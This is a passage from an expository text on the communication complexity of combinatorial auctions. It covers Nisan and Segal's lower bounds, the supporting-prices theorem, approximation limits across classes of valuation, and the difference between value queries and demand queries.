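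With one item and four possible values, the oracle needs a different message for each case in which the two bidders' values are equal. Suppose the same message worked when both values are 1 and when both are 2. Each bidder knows only their own value, so each would accept the message with either value. Both would then also accept it when bidder 1's value is 1 and bidder 2's is 2, and when the values are reversed. Bidder 2 should win in the first case and bidder 1 in the second, but the message names only one winner. The oracle therefore needs at least four messages, which take two bits.

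Verifying that an allocation is efficient can take much less communication than finding it. Segal gives a problem in which finding a solution takes exponentially more bits than verifying one. The gap cannot be larger than that, because if the oracle needs b bits, an auctioneer can try all 2^b messages and ask each bidder whether they accept each one. A low figure for the oracle therefore does not prove that an auction could find the allocation with little communication, though a high figure proves that none could.

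Counting real numbers takes care because one number can encode several. For example, alternating the digits of 0.49 and 0.99 gives 0.4999, but the nearly equal 0.5000 decodes to 0.50 and 0.00. Nisan and Segal exclude such encodings by requiring that a small error in a message have only a small effect on its meaning. The count then also predicts how many bits are needed. If bidders round the d real numbers that a procedure sends, halving the rounding error takes about d more bits.

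### Every efficient procedure reveals prices

Suppose an allocation gives bundle Sᵢ to each bidder i. Supporting prices for it consist of a price list pᵢ for each bidder, with a price for every bundle, that meets two conditions:

- No bidder would prefer a different bundle at its own prices.
- No other allocation would bring the seller more revenue at these prices.

An allocation with supporting prices is efficient. If another allocation gives bundle Tᵢ to each bidder i, the first condition implies that vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ(Sᵢ) is at least vᵢ(Tᵢ) − pᵢ(Tᵢ) for every bidder. The second implies that the sum of the pᵢ(Sᵢ) is at least the sum of the pᵢ(Tᵢ). Adding these inequalities cancels the prices and shows that the allocation with supporting prices has at least as much welfare as the other.

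Nisan and Segal prove the converse, that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation also reveals supporting prices, even if nobody ever mentions a price. In the original two-item example, bidder 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8, and bidder 2 values them at 1, 6 and 9. Suppose the auctioneer learns only the following:

- Bidder 1 values A at 3.5 or more, values B no more than A, and would gain at most 5 by adding B to A.
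- Bidder 2 values B at 5 or more, values A no more than B, and would gain at most 3.5 by adding A to B.

This is enough to prove that A should go to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. Moving B to bidder 1 would gain at most 5 and lose at least 5, moving A to bidder 2 would gain at most 3.5 and lose at least 3.5, and swapping the items would make neither bidder better off. The auctioneer can also derive prices from the same facts.

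| Bundle | Price to bidder 1 | Bidder 1's utility | Price to bidder 2 | Bidder 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 3.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| AB | 8.5 | −0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

Bidder 1 prefers A and bidder 2 prefers B. Every way of allocating both items brings in 8.5, so the seller cannot do better either.

The general proof constructs prices in the same way. For any message that proves an allocation efficient, the price of bidder i's own bundle Sᵢ is zero. The price of any other bundle T is the largest value of v(T) − v(Sᵢ) among the valuations v with which bidder i would accept the message. Some of these prices may be negative, but adding the same amount to all of a bidder's prices makes the empty bundle free and changes nothing else.

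The first condition holds because switching to T never gains the bidder more than T's price. To prove the second, suppose some other allocation brought in more revenue than the proposed one, which brings in zero. Each bidder has an accepted valuation under which switching to its bundle in that other allocation gains as much as the price, or almost as much. Since each bidder checks only its own valuation, they would all accept the message with this combination of valuations. But the other allocation would then have higher welfare, which contradicts the requirement that bidders all accept the message only when the proposed allocation is efficient.

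The model assumes honest bidders, so the theorem does not depend on incentives. Winners also don't have to pay the supporting prices. Under direct revelation, for instance, each bidder's reported valuation can serve as its price list, although a VCG auction charges winners less. Nisan and Segal mention Hudson and Sandholm's work on asking bidders questions as an example of a design that seemed to find efficient allocations without discovering prices. By the theorem, the bidders' answers must contain supporting prices.

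These prices can be simple. In the example, prices of 3.5 for A and 5 for B would have worked for both bidders. But pricing each item separately does not always work. Suppose bidder 1 values the pair at 3 and has no use for a single item, while bidder 2 values A, B and the pair at 2 each. The pair should go to bidder 1. Each item must cost at least 2, or bidder 2 would buy one, so the pair costs at least 4, more than bidder 1 will pay. A discount on the pair does not solve the problem if both bidders face the same prices, because the pair can cost at most 3 and the seller could bring in at least 4 by selling the items separately.

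A separate price list for each bidder does work. The seller can charge bidder 1 nothing for a single item and 2.5 for the pair, and charge bidder 2 a price of 2.5 for any bundle. In general, the auctioneer may need a different price for each bidder on each bundle.

### Hayek's case for prices

Economists had argued for decades about how much information prices can replace. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) objected that no central planning board could gather everything people know about their own circumstances. He argued that prices make this unnecessary. If tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that they should use less of it, not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications" that passes on only the most essential information.

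In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz and, separately, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter made part of this argument precise. They studied economies with divisible goods and convex preferences, which roughly means that people like a mixture of two equally good baskets at least as much as either basket. They showed that no procedure satisfying a continuity condition can verify an efficient allocation with fewer real numbers than market prices require. Segal calculates that n people and m goods require n(m − 1) numbers if everyone starts with a given endowment. That is 900 numbers for 100 people and ten goods, whereas a full description of their preferences could require infinitely many. In *On the informational size of message spaces*, Walker shows that the result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency but not others.

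These theorems do not apply to combinatorial auctions, because the continuity condition rules out even a simple announcement of who gets an indivisible item. Segal (2005), in *The Communication Requirements of Social Choice Rules and Supporting Budget Sets*, adds that the theorems leave open whether a discontinuous or slightly longer procedure could work without prices. The standard welfare theorems of economics do not settle whether prices are necessary either. They establish that prices can prove an allocation efficient and that someone with complete information could construct such prices, but that person could also choose the allocation directly.

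Nisan and Segal's theorem closes this gap and supports Hayek's view that prices are essential. It covers any valuations and any procedure, including procedures that don't resemble a market. But Hayek also valued prices because they are short. The price of tin can summarise a great deal of knowledge about mines and factories, whereas the prices in a combinatorial auction can be as long as the valuations they are supposed to summarise.

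### Dual valuations

To show how long the price lists must be, Nisan and Segal match each valuation v with an opponent for which every allocation is equally good. They call the opponent's valuation the dual of v. It values a bundle S at

v(all items) − v(all items except S),

which is what the first bidder would lose if it had everything and gave up S.

In the two-item example, bidder 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8. The dual bidder values A at 8 − 3 = 5, B at 8 − 4 = 4 and the pair at 8.

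| Bidder 1 gets | Dual bidder gets | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| AB | nothing | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| nothing | AB | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| A | B | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| B | A | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The oracle needs a different message for every such pair of bidders. In a second pair, bidder 1 values A at 5 instead of 4. Its dual then values A at 5, B at 3 and AB at 8, and again every allocation is worth 8. If one message worked for both pairs, bidder 1 from one pair and bidder 2 from the other would also accept it.

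| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | First bidder 1, second dual | Second bidder 1, first dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | nothing | 8 | 8 |
| nothing | AB | 8 | 8 |
| A | B | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| B | A | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

When bidder 1 has the second valuation and bidder 2 has the first dual, the only efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. A message that worked for both pairs would have to specify that allocation. But when bidder 1 has the first valuation and bidder 2 has the second dual, that allocation is the only inefficient one. Therefore, no message can work for both pairs.

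The same argument works for any two different valuations v and w. If bidder 1 gets S and bidder 2 gets the rest, welfare is v(S) + w(all) − w(S) in one mixture and w(S) + v(all) − v(S) in the other. The two sums add up to v(all) + w(all), which is 16 in the example, so the best allocation in one mixture is the worst in the other. An allocation can be efficient in both only if all allocations tie, which happens only if v and w are the same.

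The oracle thus needs as many messages as there are valuations. Specifying a valuation takes 2^m − 1 numbers, so any efficient procedure must use at least that many in the worst case. The price theorem leads to the same conclusion, because when all allocations tie, the supporting prices for bidder 1 must equal its values exactly, and so any valuation could be the price list that the auction has to find.

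With two bidders, 2^m − 1 numbers are also enough. Bidder 1 reports its whole valuation, and bidder 2 works out the best split and announces it. This halves the communication of direct revelation, and no procedure can do better in the worst case. With n bidders, all but one can report their valuations and the last can choose the allocation, which takes (n − 1)(2^m − 1) numbers. The lower bound is still 2^m − 1, because all but two of the bidders may want nothing.

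For ten bidders and twenty items, an efficient allocation therefore requires communicating between 1,048,575 and 9,437,175 numbers in the worst case, compared with 10,485,750 for full revelation. Nisan and Segal left the exact figure open, but clever questions can reduce the worst case by at most a factor of ten, and adding four items increases it by more than that.

The dual pairs are odd hard cases, because an auctioneer who faced one could choose any allocation without losing welfare. But the auctioneer cannot tell a dual pair from a similar pair in which the choice matters. When the valuations are as similar as the two above, the wrong choice reduces welfare only slightly, for example from 8 to 7. The bound on exact efficiency therefore leaves open whether a much shorter procedure could always come close to the maximum welfare.

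### Guaranteeing more than half the welfare

With two bidders, selling all the items as one lot guarantees half the maximum welfare. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half takes exponential communication.

Suppose both bidders value every bundle at either 0 or 1. The maximum welfare is then at most 2, and when it is 2, every inefficient allocation achieves at most half of it. A procedure that guarantees more than half of the maximum welfare must therefore always find an efficient allocation. The dual of a 0/1 valuation is also a 0/1 valuation, so each one still needs its own message. There are at least 2 to the power C(m, m/2) such valuations, so the procedure needs at least C(m, m/2) bits.

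An example with four items shows why finding an efficient allocation can require a lot of communication. Suppose each bidder values any three items at 1, any single item at 0, and some of the six pairs at 1. If the bidders are duals, bidder 2 values a pair exactly when bidder 1 doesn't value the other two items. No split can then satisfy both, so the maximum welfare is 1. But if bidder 2 valued one more pair, it could take that pair and leave bidder 1 with two items that bidder 1 also values, for a welfare of 2. A procedure that didn't elicit bidder 2's value for that pair would miss half the welfare. With four items there are only six pairs to check, but with forty items there are almost 138 billion bundles of twenty.

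Nisan and Segal convert the figure for forty items into typing time. At 200 keystrokes a minute and eight bits per keystroke, the bidders would have to type without a break for 164 years. The following figures repeat the calculation for other numbers of items and add the time needed over a connection that carries a billion bits a second.

| Items (m) | Typing | Fast connection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 hours | 0.0002 seconds |
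| 30 | 67 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 40 | 164 years | 2.3 minutes |
| 50 | 150,000 years | 35 hours |

The typing times exaggerate the problem for bidders who use computers, at least up to about forty items. But a bidder has to know its answers before it can send them, and the bound also implies a minimum number of queries. When every value is 0 or 1, a value query has a one-bit answer, so forty items require at least 138 billion value queries in the worst case. At one answer per second, that would take more than 4,000 years. A bidder answers a demand query by naming one of 2^40 bundles, which takes forty bits, so the auctioneer would need at least 3.4 billion demand queries.

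### More than two bidders

With n bidders, selling everything as one lot guarantees 1/n of the maximum welfare. *The communication complexity of approximate set packing and covering* (Nisan, 2002) proves the lower bound for n bidders. The proof uses many divisions of the items into n parts, one per bidder, chosen so that any two parts from different divisions share an item.

Suppose there are two bidders and four items, and consider the divisions AB|CD, AC|BD and AD|BC, where bidder 1 gets the first part and bidder 2 the second. Bidder 1's part of any one division overlaps with bidder 2's part of any other. Each bidder has a private list of divisions and wants its own part of any division on the list. If bidder 1 lists AB|CD and AC|BD, it wants AB or AC. If bidder 2 lists AC|BD, it wants BD, and both can win. If bidder 2 lists only AD|BC, it wants BC, which overlaps with both AB and AC, so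 only one of them can win.

If one division is on all n bidders' lists, every bidder can get what they want and welfare is n. If no division is on two lists, only one bidder can be satisfied and welfare is 1. A procedure that guarantees more than 1/n of the maximum welfare must tell these cases apart. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) credit Jaikumar Radhakrishnan and Venkatesh Srinivasan with the proof that this requires a number of bits at least proportional to the number of divisions divided by n, even with an oracle.

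It remains to show that there are enough divisions. Suppose we create them by putting each item into one of the n parts at random. An item has a 1/n² chance of landing in a given part of one division and a given part of another. The chance that the two parts have no item in common is therefore (1 − 1/n²)^m, which is less than e^(−m/n²). This is small enough for about e^(m/(2n²))/n divisions to exist in which all the required parts overlap. Nisan and Segal conclude that guaranteeing more than 1/n takes at least

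ln 2 · e^(m/(2n²)) / n² bits.

This is exponential in m if the number of bidders, n, is fixed. If n grows too, m must grow faster than n² for this to hold. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives the condition as m being at least n^(2+ε) for some fixed ε > 0.

The formula gives a weak bound for auctions of realistic size. With ten bidders, the lower bound is only about one bit for 1,000 items, though it reaches half a billion bits for 5,000. The two-bidder bound is more useful here. It also applies to ten bidders, because eight of them might want nothing, so guaranteeing more than half the welfare with forty items still takes at least 138 billion bits. The bounds don't settle whether a short procedure for ten bidders and forty items could guarantee, say, a third of the welfare instead of a tenth.

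When there are many bidders, simple procedures can guarantee more welfare than selling all the items as a single lot. One is a version of Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham's greedy algorithm that runs in rounds. In each round, every remaining bidder names its highest-scoring bundle of unsold items, and the bidder with the highest score wins its bundle and leaves. This keeps the algorithm's guarantee of 1/√m of the maximum welfare and takes at most n(n + 1)/2 announcements. With 100 bidders and 400 items, it guarantees a twentieth of the maximum welfare with at most 5,050 announcements, while the single lot guarantees a hundredth. Holzman and colleagues observed that even selling the items as two equal lots guarantees 2/m, which is more than the single lot guarantees if there are more than m/2 bidders.

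Nisan's 2002 paper shows that with communication polynomial in m, the best possible guarantee is essentially the better of 1/n and 1/√m. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) states that the √m-approximation is still the best possible for general valuations and honest bidders, up to a constant factor. Under an unproved assumption, fast algorithms that already have the bids face about the same limit. The communication limit needs no such assumption and applies even with unlimited computation.

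### Average-case results

Worst-case bounds would matter less if hard cases were rare, so Nisan and Segal also study bidders whose valuations come from a known probability distribution. The auctioneer then needs high welfare only on average, and it can save bits by using short codes for common messages. How much communication it needs depends on the distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on one set of valuations, for example, the auctioneer already knows the efficient allocation and needs no communication.

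Nisan and Segal prove that the problem remains hard even on average for some distributions of valuations. Their result for n bidders uses the same overlapping divisions of the items. A division that satisfies every bidder always exists, but achieving more than 1/n of the expected maximum welfare takes, on average, a number of bits exponential in m when n is fixed. The bidders' valuations are not independent in this construction, because some division must satisfy all of them.

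They also prove a result for two bidders with independent valuations. Each bidder's valuable bundles of m/2 items come from a random list. The proof uses a theorem by László Babai, Peter Frankl and János Simon, who constructed random sets for which deciding whether two of them overlap takes many bits, even if a 1% error rate is allowed. Welfare is 2 if some split of the items satisfies both bidders and 1 otherwise, so an inefficient allocation loses at least half of the maximum welfare. A procedure that achieves 99.5% of the expected maximum can therefore be wrong at most 1% of the time, so it also needs many bits.

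This bound grows with the square root of C(m, m/2). For forty items the square root is about 370,000, which must be multiplied by a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The bound doesn't cover an auctioneer who would settle for 95%, though Nisan and Segal expect that the 99.5% figure could be lowered a lot.

Neither result shows that real auctions need a lot of communication on average. Nisan and Segal do not claim that their distributions are realistic, and Segal later acknowledged that the one for independent bidders may not be natural. The results do show that measuring the average case instead of the worst case is not enough to make the problem easy. Anyone arguing that an auction needs little communication on average has to say what kind of bidders it will face.

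The price theorem depends more heavily on certainty. Segal gives an example in which two people choose among many outcomes, and each person's value for each outcome is independently 1 or 0. Suppose there are a trillion outcomes and the chance of a 1 is one in a billion. Each person then likes about 1,000 outcomes, but the chance that they like any outcome in common is about one in a million. If one person names a favourite, the choice is almost certainly efficient, and naming it takes forty bits. Finding supporting prices even half the time would take more than 1,400 bits. A procedure that only has to be right with high probability can therefore avoid finding prices, and may need far less communication as a result.

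### What the bounds rule out

Because the oracle can imitate any procedure, the bounds cover auctions with rising prices, auctions in which software chooses each question, and any future design. With general valuations and many items, any of these auctions can take prohibitively long, and an auctioneer who stops early has no guarantee that the allocation is even close to efficient.

The bounds describe the hardest valuations. When bidders have easier ones, an auction with several rounds may finish quickly and need less communication than direct revelation. In the two-item example, six rough comparisons were enough to prove the allocation efficient, and neither bidder had to give an exact value. A designer can hope for similar savings in many auctions, but cannot promise them for every set of bidders.

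Nisan and Segal consider communication a more serious obstacle in practice than computation. The communication bound for two bidders gives an exact minimum for each number of items, whereas NP-completeness sets no minimum amount of computation for an auction of a particular size. In the early 2000s, software could already find the best allocation with hundreds of items and thousands of bids, but simulations of auctions that elicit general valuations had not gone beyond about a dozen items.

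They compare general valuations with a few thousand submitted bids. Bidders seldom have complete valuations to send, but if their computers already held them for forty items, the ranking could be reversed. At eight bytes per value, each report would take about twenty hours to send over the fast connection, while the simple dynamic programme for choosing the winners would run for centuries.

Nisan and Segal compare their results to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for all possible voter preferences. Researchers then began to study which rules work well when voters' preferences have some structure. Nisan and Segal think that anyone who proposes a combinatorial auction should similarly have to show which kinds of bidders it works well for.

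## When do particular preferences or several rounds reduce communication?

Nisan and Segal's bounds apply when bidders may have any valuation. An auctioneer who knows that the items do not complement one another can often run the auction with communication that is only polynomial in the numbers of items and bidders. The welfare achievable with that much communication depends on the kind of valuation, and in some cases on whether the auction has more than one round.

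### Five classes of valuation

Researchers commonly sort valuations without complements into five classes, each of which contains the one before. The table gives a three-item example of each class, chosen to fall outside the class in the row above.

| Class | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
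| Submodular | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| XOS | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Subadditive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A valuation satisfies gross substitutes if a rise in some items' prices never makes the bidder drop another item. This is the condition under which the VCG auction's weaknesses disappear. Additive valuations satisfy it because the bidder adds up the items' values and so decides on each item separately. The valuation in the second row also satisfies it, and could belong to a traveller who will use only one of three flights and likes the third best.

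A valuation is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. In the third row, a shipper has two tonnes to move, A and B are one-tonne vans, and C is a two-tonne lorry. Suppose the vans cost 0.5 each and the lorry costs 1.2. The shipper takes both vans, for a utility of 1. If the price of van A rises to 0.9, the vans yield 0.6 and the lorry 0.8, so she switches to the lorry. She drops van B although its price has not changed, which violates gross substitutes.

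Every gross-substitutes valuation is submodular. Suppose one were not, so that B added more value to some bundle S if the bidder also had A. If the items in S are free and everything else except A and B is priced too high for the bidder to buy, A and B are complements, so at some prices the bidder wants both but would not buy either alone. Raising A's price far enough then makes the bidder drop B too, which the gross-substitutes condition rules out.

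A valuation is XOS if the value of each bundle is the highest total it gets from any of several additive price lists. The name is short for an XOR of ORs of single-item bids. In the fourth row, a company can use only one of two frequency bands. The list for one band has licences A and B at 2 each, and the list for the other has licence C at 3. B adds nothing to C alone but adds 1 to A and C together, so the valuation is not submodular.

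Any submodular valuation can be put in this form. Adding a bundle's items one at a time and recording how much value each adds produces a list that sums to the bundle's value. The list never overstates the value of another bundle, because an item adds at least as much when fewer items come before it. Together, the lists for every bundle reproduce the valuation.

A valuation is subadditive if no bundle is worth more than the combined value of any two parts that make it up. XOS valuations are subadditive because each part of a bundle is worth at least its total on the price list that sets the bundle's value. The bidder in the last row values one or two items at 1 and all three at 2. If a price list totaled 2 for all three items, some pair would total at least 4/3. Every pair is worth only 1, so the valuation is not XOS.

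The bidders in the first two-item example belong to none of these classes, because the items are complements for both.

### What polynomial communication achieves

The figures below are the best approximations with polynomial communication if bidders are honest, where 1 means full efficiency. Most of the figures for many bidders come from Qiu and colleagues. Those for two bidders come from Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, who surveyed earlier results and settled the subadditive case themselves in *Settling the Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Two Subadditive Buyers*.

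| Class | Achievable | Impossible to beat | Two bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | just under e/(e−1) ≈ 1.582 | 2e/(2e−1) ≈ 1.225 | between 1.06 and 1.31 |
| XOS | e/(e−1) ≈ 1.582 | e/(e−1) | 4/3 |
| Subadditive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| General | order √m | order √m | 2 |

Only the submodular row has a gap. There, "just under" means an improvement of 0.00001, which matters mainly because it shows that e/(e−1) is not the limit.

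With two bidders, selling all the items as one lot gives a 2-approximation. If both bidders are subadditive, the auctioneer can achieve the same ratio in expectation by tossing a coin for each item, without asking them anything. Ezra and colleagues proved that doing noticeably better with two subadditive bidders requires exponential communication.

One proof uses a large family of subadditive valuations in which the value of any bundle plus the value of the remaining items equals the value of the complete set. If both bidders have the same valuation from this family, every way of dividing the items gives the same welfare. If their valuations differ, some division gives almost twice as much. An auctioneer who guarantees more than half of the maximum welfare must therefore detect whether the two valuations are identical, and without randomness this takes as many bits as writing one of them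 down. A longer proof shows that randomised procedures need on the order of e^√m bits to guarantee a share of 1/2 + 6/log₂ m, where m is the number of items. With fewer than 4,096 items that share is more than 1, so the theorem gives no bound for auctions of ordinary size.

### How prices solve the gross-substitutes case

Gross-substitutes valuations reduce the communication needed because one price per item is enough to support an efficient allocation. Nisan and Segal describe a procedure that finds such prices through demand queries.

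Suppose bidder 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 5, while bidder 2 values them at 2, 6 and 7. Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 yields a welfare of 10. For any item prices, the sum of the prices and each bidder's largest possible gain at those prices is at least the maximum welfare. This is because a bidder's value for its bundle in the efficient allocation equals the bundle's price plus its gain from that bundle, which is at most its largest possible gain. At zero prices both bidders want the pair, and the sum is 5 + 7 = 12. If A costs 2 and B costs 3, bidder 1 gains 2 from A, bidder 2 gains 3 from B, and the sum is 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10. No allocation can therefore be worth more than 10, so giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 is efficient.

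The auctioneer therefore looks for the lowest such sum. It chooses a price pⱼ for each item and a target wᵢ for each bidder's utility to minimise

p₁ + … + pₘ + w₁ + … + wₙ,

where wᵢ must be at least vᵢ(S) minus the price of S for every bidder i and bundle S. This is the dual of the linear programme that finds the best allocation when the auctioneer may sell fractions of bundles. The original programme has one variable for every bidder and bundle. The dual has only m + n variables but one constraint for every bidder and bundle. With ten bidders and twenty items, it has 30 variables and more than ten million constraints.

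One demand query per bidder is enough to check all the constraints, because if the gain from a bidder's favourite bundle does not exceed its target, the gain from any other bundle cannot either. Suppose the auctioneer tries prices of 2 and 3 with targets of 1 and 3, for a total of 9. Bidder 1 names A and its value of 4, so it would gain 2, which exceeds its target of 1, and that constraint fails. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, uses each failed constraint to rule out part of the remaining range of prices and targets. The number of steps is polynomial in m + n and in the number of digits of precision.

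With gross substitutes, selling fractions of bundles never yields more than selling whole ones, so the lowest sum equals the maximum welfare. The auctioneer can then allocate the items one at a time, trying each bidder in turn and keeping a choice that does not lower the attainable total. This repeats the search at most mn times. With complements the method can fail, as in the earlier auction where accepting half of each of three bids raised 15, but accepting only whole bids raised 10.

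The linear programme may also assign fractions of bundles to XOS bidders, but the auctioneer can treat these as probabilities, drawing one bundle for each bidder and holding a lottery for any item in more than one drawn bundle. If each of two bidders draws an item half the time, a bidder who has drawn it faces a rival half the time and wins half of those lotteries, so it keeps the item with probability 3/4. With more bidders, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 63%. An XOS bidder keeps at least that share of its value on average, because the price list behind the value is additive. A subadditive bidder can lose more. In the last row of the first table, losing one of three items halves the bundle's value.

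### Why exact efficiency is still hard for submodular bidders

Finding an exactly efficient allocation requires exponentially more communication with submodular valuations than with gross substitutes, even though the submodular class looks only slightly more general. Nisan and Segal show this with valuations that differ only on bundles containing half the items.

Suppose a bidder for four items values any single item at 0.5, any three or more at 1, and each pair at some amount between 0.75 and 1. The first item adds 0.5, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, the third at most 0.25 and the fourth nothing, so the valuation is submodular for any choice of the six pair values in that range. Suppose a second bidder has the same values for one, three and four items, but values each pair at 1.75 minus the first bidder's value for the other two items. Every even split is then worth exactly 1.75 in total,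 while a three-to-one split is worth 1.5.

The opponent plays the same role as the dual valuation in the general proof, so an efficient procedure must communicate at least C(m, m/2) − 1 real numbers in the worst case. For twenty items, that is 184,755 numbers, compared with 1,048,575 for general valuations.

Nisan and Segal's argument implies that, with m items, guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(2m) of the maximum welfare takes at least C(m, m/2) − 1 bits. With twenty items, this rules out procedures with little communication only for guarantees above 97.5%. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan's greedy procedure guarantees half of the maximum welfare. It offers the items in a fixed order and gives each to the bidder for whom it adds the most value. With ten bidders and twenty items, the bidders report only 200 numbers.

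### Identical items

The difference between exact and approximate efficiency is largest when the items are identical, so that a bidder cares only about how many it gets. A full report then contains m numbers instead of 2^m − 1. Achieving exact efficiency still requires communicating at least m numbers in the worst case, because the dual of such a valuation also depends only on the number of items, so the general argument applies.

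Finding an approximately optimal allocation takes far less communication. Suppose two bidders compete for a million identical items, and each values the whole million at 1. Each bidder rounds its value for every number of items down to the nearest hundredth. The rounded value can rise at most 100 times as the number of items grows, so the bidder only has to report where the rises occur. Each position takes 20 bits, so a report takes at most 2,000 bits. Rounding lowers each bidder's value by less than 0.01, so the auctioneer achieves at least 98% of the maximum welfare. Doubling the number of items would add at most 100 bits to each report.

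For a fixed level of accuracy, communication therefore grows only with log m. But Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/(4m) of the maximum takes at least m − 1 bits, which is 999,999 in this example.

### Value queries and demand queries

The gross-substitutes procedure relies on demand queries, and the type of query matters for other classes of valuations too. Blumrosen and Nisan show that an auctioneer can replace a value query with mt demand queries, where t is the number of bits in a value. The bidder from the first two-item example values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8. If B is priced out of reach, the bidder buys A at any price below 4. If A is free, the bidder buys B at any price below 8 − 4 = 4. The auctioneer can add these limits to find that the pair is worth 4 + 4 = 8. If values are whole numbers up to 15, finding each limit takes four queries, by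 repeatedly halving the range.

Replacing one demand query can take exponentially many value queries. Suppose bidder 1 values every bundle at 2 per item, except for one hidden bundle of half the items, which is worth 2 more. Bidder 2 values every non-empty bundle at 2 per item plus 1. The efficient allocation gives bidder 1 the hidden bundle. A single demand query with every item priced slightly above 2 reveals that bundle, because it is the only one bidder 1 would want to buy. With twenty items, an auctioneer limited to value queries may have to ask about 184,755 of the 184,756 possible ten-item bundles.

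The gap also affects what an auctioneer can guarantee with a polynomial number of questions. *Tight Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions* (Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák, 2007) established the limits of value queries for submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders.

| Class | Value queries | Demand queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | e/(e−1) | just under e/(e−1) |
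| XOS | order √m | e/(e−1) |
| Subadditive | order √m | 2 |
| General | between m/log m and m/√(log m) | order √m |

The proof for XOS bidders gives each one a hidden favourite bundle. With 10,000 items, for example, 100 bidders might each have a separate favourite bundle of 100 items, worth 1 per item. Almost any bundle the auctioneer asks about contains about the same share of a bidder's favourite items as of the other items. The valuations also contain enough other price lists to mask the queried bundle's small overlap with the favourites, so the bidder's answer reveals nothing about them. A single demand query with every item priced at 0.9 would reveal the favourite bundle.

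For gross-substitutes bidders, value queries and demand queries are about equally powerful. *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (2020) describes how to answer a demand query using value queries. The method starts with any bundle and repeatedly makes the best small change. When there is one unit of each item, each change adds, drops or swaps an item, and the method uses on the order of m³ queries. The shipper's example shows why the method needs gross substitutes. At the original prices, the lorry gives her a utility of 0.8, and no single change improves on it, although the two vans would give her 1.

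Demand queries can require far more communication than other methods. In *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, Nisan and Segal (2004) consider two bidders who value bundles of half the items at 0 or 1, smaller bundles at 0 and larger ones at 1. Each bidder accepts, meaning values its share at 1, more than half of the even splits, so both must accept at least one split in common. To find one, the auctioneer divides the list of splits in two and asks each bidder how many it accepts in each part. In at least one part, the two counts add up to more than the number of splits there, so that part must contain a split that both accept. The auctioneer keeps that part and repeats the step until one split is left. With twenty items, this takes at most 18 steps and 1,296 bits. An auctioneer that uses only demand or value queries needs at least 92,377 of them in the worst case to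 do better than giving everything to one bidder.

That worst case depends on how the two bidders' preferences are related. If each bidder's preferred splits are random and independent of the other's, the auctioneer can propose splits one by one and expect to find an efficient one within eight queries.

### Adding bidders with short valuations

In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues proved that adding bidders whose whole valuations fit in a short message makes the problem harder, even though the auctioneer can simply ask for those valuations. If they join an auction with subadditive bidders, the best approximation factor achievable with polynomial communication rises from 2 to 3. If they join XOS bidders, it rises from e/(e−1) to 2. The lower bounds hold even if each added bidder is single-minded, meaning that it wants only one particular bundle.

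A simple method gives the auctioneer a 3-approximation. The auctioneer finds the best allocation among the short-valuation bidders alone, finds a 2-approximation among the subadditive bidders alone, and keeps the better of the two. If the best overall allocation gives the first group a welfare of 1 and the second group 2, each of these allocations achieves a welfare of at least 1, a third of the optimal total.

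The lower bound for XOS bidders uses items arranged in a grid, for example one with four rows and six columns. Each of four XOS bidders wants items only from its own row, and each of six single-minded bidders wants one complete column. Every XOS bidder has a private list of pairs of columns and is satisfied if it gets its row's items in any pair on the list. Only one pair, columns 5 and 6, is on all four lists. Suppose satisfying an XOS bidder adds 1/4 to welfare and satisfying a single-minded bidder adds 1/6. Giving columns 5 and 6 to the XOS bidders satisfies all four and leaves four complete columns for the single-minded bidders, so welfare is 1 + 4/6, or about 1.67.

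An auctioneer who does not find the common pair might satisfy the XOS bidders with columns 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 1 and 3. Every column then lacks an item, so no single-minded bidder wins and welfare is 1. Welfare is also 1 if the single-minded bidders get all the columns. In larger versions, the private lists are exponentially long and the common set contains only a small share of the columns. The welfare of the best allocation then approaches 2, but a procedure with polynomial communication cannot achieve much more than 1.

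The XOS bidders want different rows here, so they never compete with one another. The problem is hard because the single-minded bidders make it important for the XOS bidders to choose the same columns. For subadditive bidders, Qiu and colleagues replace each column with a hard subadditive auction. The best allocation is then worth almost 3, and the auctioneer can again secure only about 1.

These constructions need many single-minded bidders. If there are only ten, the auctioneer can try all 1,024 sets of winners among them, each time running the usual 2-approximation for the subadditive bidders on the remaining items.

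### What several rounds save

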